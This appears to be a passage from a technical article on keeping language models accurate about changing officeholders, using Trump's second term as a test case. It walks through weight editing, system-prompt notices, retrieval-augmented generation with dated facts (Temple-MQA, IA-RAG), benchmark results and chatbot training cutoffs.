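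| Stage | Mid-2018 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | Biden | Biden | Biden | Biden |
| After the second edit | Trump | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| Right answer in 2026 | Trump | Biden | Trump | Trump |

The second edit appears to repair the model's memory of 2018, although it added no information about that year. The same kind of edit for a new officeholder, such as Harris, would leave 2018 wrong, so a former officeholder's return hides part of the damage.

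A PRISM-style edit in 2025 would use three dated prompts and one undated one:

λ₁L(Trump | 2018) + λ₂L(Biden | 2022) + λ₃L(Trump | 2026) + λ₄L(Trump | no date) + Ω(δ)

Huang and colleagues' general formula allows this, but they tested only one old and one new answer and left longer histories to future work. Their tests could not reveal two difficulties that arise when a former officeholder returns.

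One problem is that Trump's return to office would change the balance of the weights. In an ordinary handover, the default gives the new holder a total weight of 3 (1 for the dated prompt and 2 for the undated one) and the old holder 2. Giving each past term a weight of 2 would put 5 on Trump and 2 on Biden. Restoring the ratio of 3 to 2 would require raising Biden's weight to about 3.3. In the researchers' trials, raising the weight on the old answer improved historical recall up to a point but eventually reduced recall of the new answer, so finding the best setting for three terms would require separate trials.

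The other difficulty is how later layers respond to the date. Let s(t) be Biden's lead over Trump at time t. For an ordinary handover, it is enough for s to rise or fall steadily with the year, since the answer changes only once. Trump's return requires s to be negative in 2018, positive in 2022 and negative again in 2026. If s were a straight line, its value in 2022 would be the average of the other two:

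s(2022) = ½(s(2018) + s(2026))

A straight line cannot be negative at two dates and positive midway between them, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive average. A curve such as s(t) = 4 − (t − 2023)² can, since it is positive only between 2021 and 2025. Real models may compute something similar, because Govindan and colleagues found units that respond to particular years. But an edit that relies on a contrast between "earlier" and "later" could pass every test in TimeConflict and still fail in this case.

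The same reasoning suggests that if the 2025 edit included only Biden for 2022 and Trump for 2026, preserving Biden's term could damage the model's knowledge of Trump's first term. A straight line through those two points favours Biden even more in 2018 than in 2022.

### What to ask after the second edit

None of these benchmarks tests such a return with dates. AToKe's example chain stops at Biden. Some of its athletes may have rejoined an old team, but Yin and colleagues don't report those cases separately. Each TimeConflict record has one change between two different answers. MTKE comes closest. Its example lists Trump, Biden and Trump with exact dates, but the edit covers only the change from Biden to Trump, and none of the sample questions is about 2017 to 2021. The 2023 experiment that changed facts and changed them back had no dates, and its middle answer was false.

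A developer who edits in Trump's return should at least ask these questions:

| Question | Right answer | Possible fault if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who was president in mid-2018? | Trump | The edit preserved only the most recent former holder |
| Who was president in mid-2022? | Biden | The second edit overwrote the first |
| Who was president in mid-2026? | Trump | The edit failed, or an older answer came back |
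| Who is president? | Trump | The edit works only with a date |
| Who was the previous president? | Biden | The model has the names but not their order |
| When was Trump president? | 2017 to 2021 and since 2025 | The edit changed names but not terms |
| Which office did Biden hold in mid-2022? | President | The edit works only from office to person |
| Who was president in mid-2014? | Obama | The edit spread to a term it should not have touched |
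| Who is vice president? | JD Vance | The model did not update a related office |
| Who was president of France in mid-2022? | Emmanuel Macron | The edit spread to other countries |

Each question needs several wordings, with the date both before and after "United States", because an edit can work for one sentence and fail for another. Some questions should call for a paragraph-long answer, since contradictions may only appear in longer text. The developer should also ask every question before the first edit and after each edit. Otherwise, a correct answer for 2018 could have survived the edits, come from one of them, or appeared only because the second edit made the model answer "Trump" for every year.

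Researchers could also apply the comparison between returns and ordinary successions to edits. They would first change the president from Trump to Biden in two copies of a model, then change Biden to Trump in one copy and to an invented successor in the other. Both copies would have had the same number of edits, so if the first made more errors about who was president in 2022, that would suggest the repeated name was the cause.

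## Supplying the office holder through prompts and retrieved documents

A developer can also put the name of the office holder in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to write the name by hand, but a program can also find it in documents or in a store of dated facts. None of these methods damages what the model has already learned about 2018 or 2022, but each can supply a name without the dates when that person held office.

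### Naming the president in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes system prompts from its Claude chat apps. The published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes the current date, which the app fills in at the start of each conversation. The date helps a model choose among names it has learned, but it can't supply a name the model has never seen. Telling a model the year also doesn't always change the year its verb tenses imply.

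Some prompts therefore state the fact itself. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included the line "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States", along with the date of his inauguration and the name of the candidate he defeated. Later prompts dropped it:

| Model | Date of prompt | Reliable cutoff | Names the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | End of May 2025 | Yes |
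| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Start of August 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | No |

The blogger Simon Willison attributes the line partly to the model's training cutoff. Yet Trump had been back in office for four months by the end of May 2025, so the training text probably covered his return. Anthropic apparently didn't rely on those four months of text to outweigh the four years of Biden's presidency. Opus 4.7 had a year of text about the second term.

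All four prompts also contain a general rule that when someone asks about current officeholders, the model should give the most recent name it has, warn that the answer may be outdated and suggest a web search. This rule covers every office but doesn't supply newer names.

The line about Trump covers one office at one time. It doesn't mention the vice president, Biden's term or Trump's first term, so a model that had merged Trump's two terms could follow it and still name him as president in 2022. The line also applies only in Anthropic's own apps, so a company that builds a product on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface has to write its own. Someone also has to change the line when the next president takes office.

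Extending the method to other offices would take constant work, because a developer would have to add each handover to the prompt, in effect maintaining a database there. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues has 8,746 handovers from 15 years, or about 580 a year, even after its filters removed many others.

Single notices still make sense for facts that many users will ask about. Willison (2026) quotes one from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and access returned on 1 July. Because these events came after the training cutoff, the prompt adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". It also warns that things may have changed since and instructs the model to check when it can search.

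An equally careful line about the presidency, about as long as Anthropic's version, could read "As of 5 December 2026: Trump 2017–2021, Biden 2021–2025, Trump since 20 January 2025." It gives the right holder for 2018, 2022 and 2026, and its opening date shows when someone last checked it.

### Searching documents for the name

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant text for each question and adds it to the prompt. In the basic version, a program splits documents into chunks, and a model called an encoder converts each chunk, and later the question, into a vector. The program picks the chunks whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector and places them before the question in the prompt. The language model reads the prompt and answers. An editor can correct the system by adding a document, without any training.

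Similarity search is much better at matching text by subject than by time. Wang and colleagues point out that questions about "policies before 2008" and "policies after 2008" have nearly identical vectors, although they need different answers. Similarly, the sentence "President Trump signed the bill" could come from 2018 or 2026. If a chunk from each year has the same words, the two have the same vector, and ranking by similarity can't place the newer one higher. Because the question "Who is the president?" contains no name to match, a 2022 chunk about President Biden may score about as well as either of them.

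The language model can often resolve this if the chunks include dates, but a chunk can lose its date when the program splits a page. Suppose a news page from August 2023 has its date at the top and the words "former President Trump" in the twelfth paragraph. In December 2026, a search for Trump's court cases returns only the twelfth paragraph. "Former" was correct when the page was published, but the model can't tell from the chunk when that was. This is probably how the chatbot on America.gov came to call the sitting president a former one. A missing date wouldn't cause this error in a paragraph about former President Obama, since that description is still true.

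Attaching the publication date to every chunk would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a 2026 article about the 2023 indictments, and a website can change an old page without changing its date. It is safer to rewrite the statement with its date when storing it, for example as "Trump was out of office in August 2023", which stays true after he returns to office.

### When the document and the model's memory disagree

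Retrieval works only if the model uses the retrieved document when its own memory is outdated and ignores documents about the wrong period. In a 2025 benchmark by Dumitru and colleagues, the correct Wikipedia infobox made GPT-4o mini's lists of positions and teams much more accurate. But in EvolveBench, another 2025 benchmark, an accurate paragraph about the wrong period made GPT-4o's answers worse, and the model repeated the paragraph's answer more often when the paragraph had no dates.

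Together these results suggest that models usually accept the text they are given, and that dates are one of the few things that make them less likely to do so. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at rejecting irrelevant text. EvolveBench also made the conflict deliberately hard by choosing a paragraph on the right subject, although a similarity search would tend to select such a paragraph too.

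A user's message can conflict with the model's memory as well. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a rule that the model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff if it can't check them with a search. If someone writes in December 2026 that a company replaced its chief executive in October, the model should neither insist on the old name nor adopt the new one. This avoids denying a real change or confirming a false one, but it leaves open who holds the office.

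### Temple-MQA: a graph of dated facts

If similarity search can't separate dates, a program can compare them directly, as a database does. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, Temple-MQA, designed for questions that combine several facts, such as "Who is the wife of the US president?" The answer to that question changes whenever the president does.

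The system first has a language model convert each sentence into a record. One of the examples in its instructions is Obama's presidency:

(United States, the president is, person, 2009, 2017, Obama)

The word "person" gives the type of answer, which helps distinguish Washington the man from Washington the city. The records form a graph in which each fact is a link from a subject to an object, labelled with its dates. Trump's two terms would be separate links between the same pair, so the graph can represent a return to office. The system also adds other names for the subject, such as "USA", from Wikidata.

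A language model breaks the question into steps and extracts the period the question covers. For each step, the system keeps only the stored facts with the right subject and dates, then ranks them by how well the relation and the type of answer match. If the best match scores above a threshold, the system uses that fact. Otherwise it prompts the language model to answer from memory. The threshold settles conflicts between the stored facts and the model's memory, but the score measures only how well a fact fits the question, not whether the fact is reliable.

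Cheng and colleagues tested the system on AToKe, the benchmark of successive office holders and team members that Yin and colleagues built for editing. They compared it with MeLLo and PokeMQA, which store facts as sentences and find them by similarity. All three used GPT-J and had every fact in the store at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to dated questions:

| Method | New holder, one change | Former holder, one change | New holder, two changes | Former holders, two changes |
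|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 83.8 | 48.2 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| PokeMQA | 90.9 | 62.5 | 72.7 | 41.0 |
| Temple-MQA | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.4 |

MeLLo and PokeMQA were already poor at finding former holders after one change of office holder. A second change gave the search more holders to choose between, and both methods got worse at both tasks. Temple-MQA's scores barely declined. ROME with METO, which edits weights, found only 20 percent of former holders after a single edit.

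The comparison with weight editing needs some care, because Temple-MQA could look up the former holders in its store. The researchers also tested it without the older facts, on their own benchmark of 2,000 questions. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, Temple-MQA answered 81.6 percent of the historical questions correctly when the store included the older facts. Without them, it answered 33.1 percent correctly, slightly fewer than MeLLo (36.6 percent). So a developer who enters only the newest president can't expect the system to do well on questions about earlier ones.

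Errors in the store also spread to other questions. MQuAKE, one benchmark in the study, uses invented changes, including one that moves Nigeria to North America. Another question asked for the continent of a man whose invented citizenship was Nigerian. The expected answer was Africa, but when the store held all the changes at once, the system could find Nigeria's altered location and answer North America. Likewise, a wrong name for the president in 2022 would produce a wrong name for the president's wife.

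The date filter has a flaw in its published form. It keeps a fact only if

fact start ≥ question start and fact end ≤ question end

That works for "Who was president from 2021 to 2025?", since Biden's term fits exactly. For "Who was president in 2022?", it rejects Biden because his term began before 2022, and no other president fits either. The system would then presumably fall back on the model's memory. A filter for overlapping periods avoids this:

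fact start < question end and fact end > question start

The problem can't show up in AToKe, because its dated questions state the whole term. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test questions with words like "current" or "previous", because the method needs explicit dates. If a question about the president has no date, something other than the method has to assume one.

### IA-RAG: retrieving by intervals

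IA-RAG, which Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, works with ordinary documents and handles questions that give the time indirectly. A language model reads each chunk and extracts events with their start and end dates, marking any dates that are uncertain. For example, it would turn "early 2018" into 1 January to 30 April 2018 and mark it as uncertain. Another pass removes duplicates under a strict rule that one event may cover only one continuous period, which should keep Trump's terms separate.

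The program then links events on similar subjects and labels each link with one of Allen's thirteen relations, such as "before" or "meets". It groups linked events, summarizes each group and repeats the process for up to four levels. The language model also uses neighbouring events to narrow uncertain dates. If a document gives the end of Biden's term only as "early 2025", a linked event, Trump's second inauguration on 20 January, could supply the exact day.

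The language model works out which period each question is about. The program then finds similar events and summaries, compares their dates with that period, and follows their links toward it. If a search for the president in 2022 finds Trump's first term, which ended too early, the program moves forward in time, and if it finds his second term, it moves backward. It can therefore reach Biden even when the similarity search missed him.

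Wang and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Almost all the questions in two of them, TimeQA and TempReason, contain explicit dates. ComplexTR has more indirect questions, such as who someone's employer was three years after they left an earlier one. DyG-RAG, an earlier system, stores dated events but doesn't use Allen's relations.

| System | TimeQA (2,613 questions) | TempReason (5,397) | ComplexTR (329) |
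|---|---|---|---|
| Basic similarity search | 56.3 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| DyG-RAG | 58.8 | 84.8 | 55.6 |
| IA-RAG | 61.7 | 80.2 | 66.0 |
| IA-RAG without following interval links | 57.9 | 77.4 | 61.7 |
| IA-RAG without narrowing dates | 60.8 | 79.7 | 63.5 |

Storing events with dates clearly helps on TempReason, where both dated systems scored at least 9 points higher than basic search. The benefit of intervals is less certain. IA-RAG scored lower than DyG-RAG on TempReason, and its large lead on ComplexTR comes from about 34 questions. Following the interval links accounts for about 14 of them, and narrowing the dates for about 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

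One of the paper's examples shows that a system can calculate the wrong date and still answer correctly. The question was where the mathematician Karl Menger worked three years and two months before February 1930, which is December 1926. IA-RAG calculated October 1926 and answered the University of Amsterdam, which was still correct because Menger stayed there until 1927. DyG-RAG calculated the right month but named the wrong university.

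### One missing end event

IA-RAG instructs the model writing the answer to treat holding an office as a lasting state and, if it finds no explicit end before the date in question, to "assume the holder remains in position". Some rule of this kind is necessary, because documents rarely restate that someone is still in office. Like inertia in the event calculus, though, the rule turns missing information into a definite answer.

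Suppose the complete record has five events:

1. Trump takes office on 20 January 2017.
2. Trump leaves office on 20 January 2021.
3. Biden takes office on 20 January 2021.
4. Biden leaves office on 20 January 2025.
5. Trump takes office on 20 January 2025.

Applying the rule literally gives these answers when the search misses an event:

| What the search misses | Mid-2018 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 |
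|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trump | Biden | Trump |
| Trump leaving in 2021 | Trump | Trump and Biden | Trump |
| Biden leaving in 2025 | Trump | Biden | Biden and Trump |
| Trump leaving and Biden arriving in 2021 | Trump | Trump | Trump |

When only Trump's departure is missing, two presidents appear for 2022, so the error is at least visible. A capable model would probably infer from Biden's inauguration that Trump's term had ended. Another instruction supports this inference because it lets the model assume continuity only when no change is mentioned. The last row is worse because it gives one plausible name for every date. A search that returned only Trump's two inaugurations would produce the same three names.

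Because Trump returned to office, a question about the current president also fails to reveal the missing departure. In mid-2026, the unfinished first term and the actual second term both give Trump as the answer. If Harris had taken office in 2025, the unfinished term would have given Trump and the actual term Harris, and the question would have exposed the gap.

For offices with a single holder, IA-RAG could apply the event calculus rule that each inauguration ends the previous presidency, and search for events about the office as well as the person. It would still need evidence that the record is complete, so "no end found in documents up to June 2026" is a more accurate basis for an answer than "still in office".

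None of the published comparisons removes the rule about offices, so its effect on the scores is unknown. The instructions require the model to label answers that rest on inference, which gives the user some warning. They also give the original text precedence when it conflicts with the dated events. This protects against mistakes in extracting the events, but it would also let an undated chunk with "former President Trump" override a correct record of his second term.

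### What chatbots knew without searching in autumn 2026

How often any of this matters depends on how recent the model's own memory is. In *How Stale Is Your AI?*, a list of 20 models last checked on 16 September 2026, Jozefiak (2026) found a published training cutoff for only ten. Here are five of them, with the time from Trump's second inauguration to the cutoff:

| Model | Released | Training cutoff | Second term covered |
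|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | August 2024 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | January 2025 | Less than two weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | July 2025 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | About 13 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | About 16 months |

A model's release date is a poor guide to how recent its training data is. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out four months after Claude Haiku 4.5, but its cutoff is six months earlier, and Llama 4's cutoff was eight months before its release. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Their training data includes about 17 months of text from Trump's second term, so they should rarely need a search to name the president, but they do need one for any office that changed hands in the second half of 2026.

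All the main chatbots can search the web, but they don't start a search in the same way. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, compared the makers' help pages in September:

| Chatbot | When it searches |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By itself, when a question is about something current |
| Gemini | Through Google, which doesn't explain when |
| Claude | When the user has switched search on for the conversation |
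| Perplexity | As its main way of answering |
| Grok | On the web and on X |

All five offer basic search for free and show their sources, so a user can check the date of the page behind an answer.

Even with search on, a model may have to decide whether a question needs it. In an update on election safeguards, Anthropic describes testing this with more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, including questions about who the candidates were. Questions about candidates in a coming election are easy cases because they obviously depend on recent news. A question about an office holder can look like settled history, and a model that is confident in the old name may not search. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect such cases by probing a model's internal state, but their probe found few of them.

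A rule based on the type of question, like Anthropic's rule about current officeholders, doesn't depend on the model noticing its own mistake, but the model still has to recognize that a question is of that type. The America.gov user who got the wrong title for Trump had asked whether any president had ever been criminally indicted, which doesn't look like a question about who is in office now.
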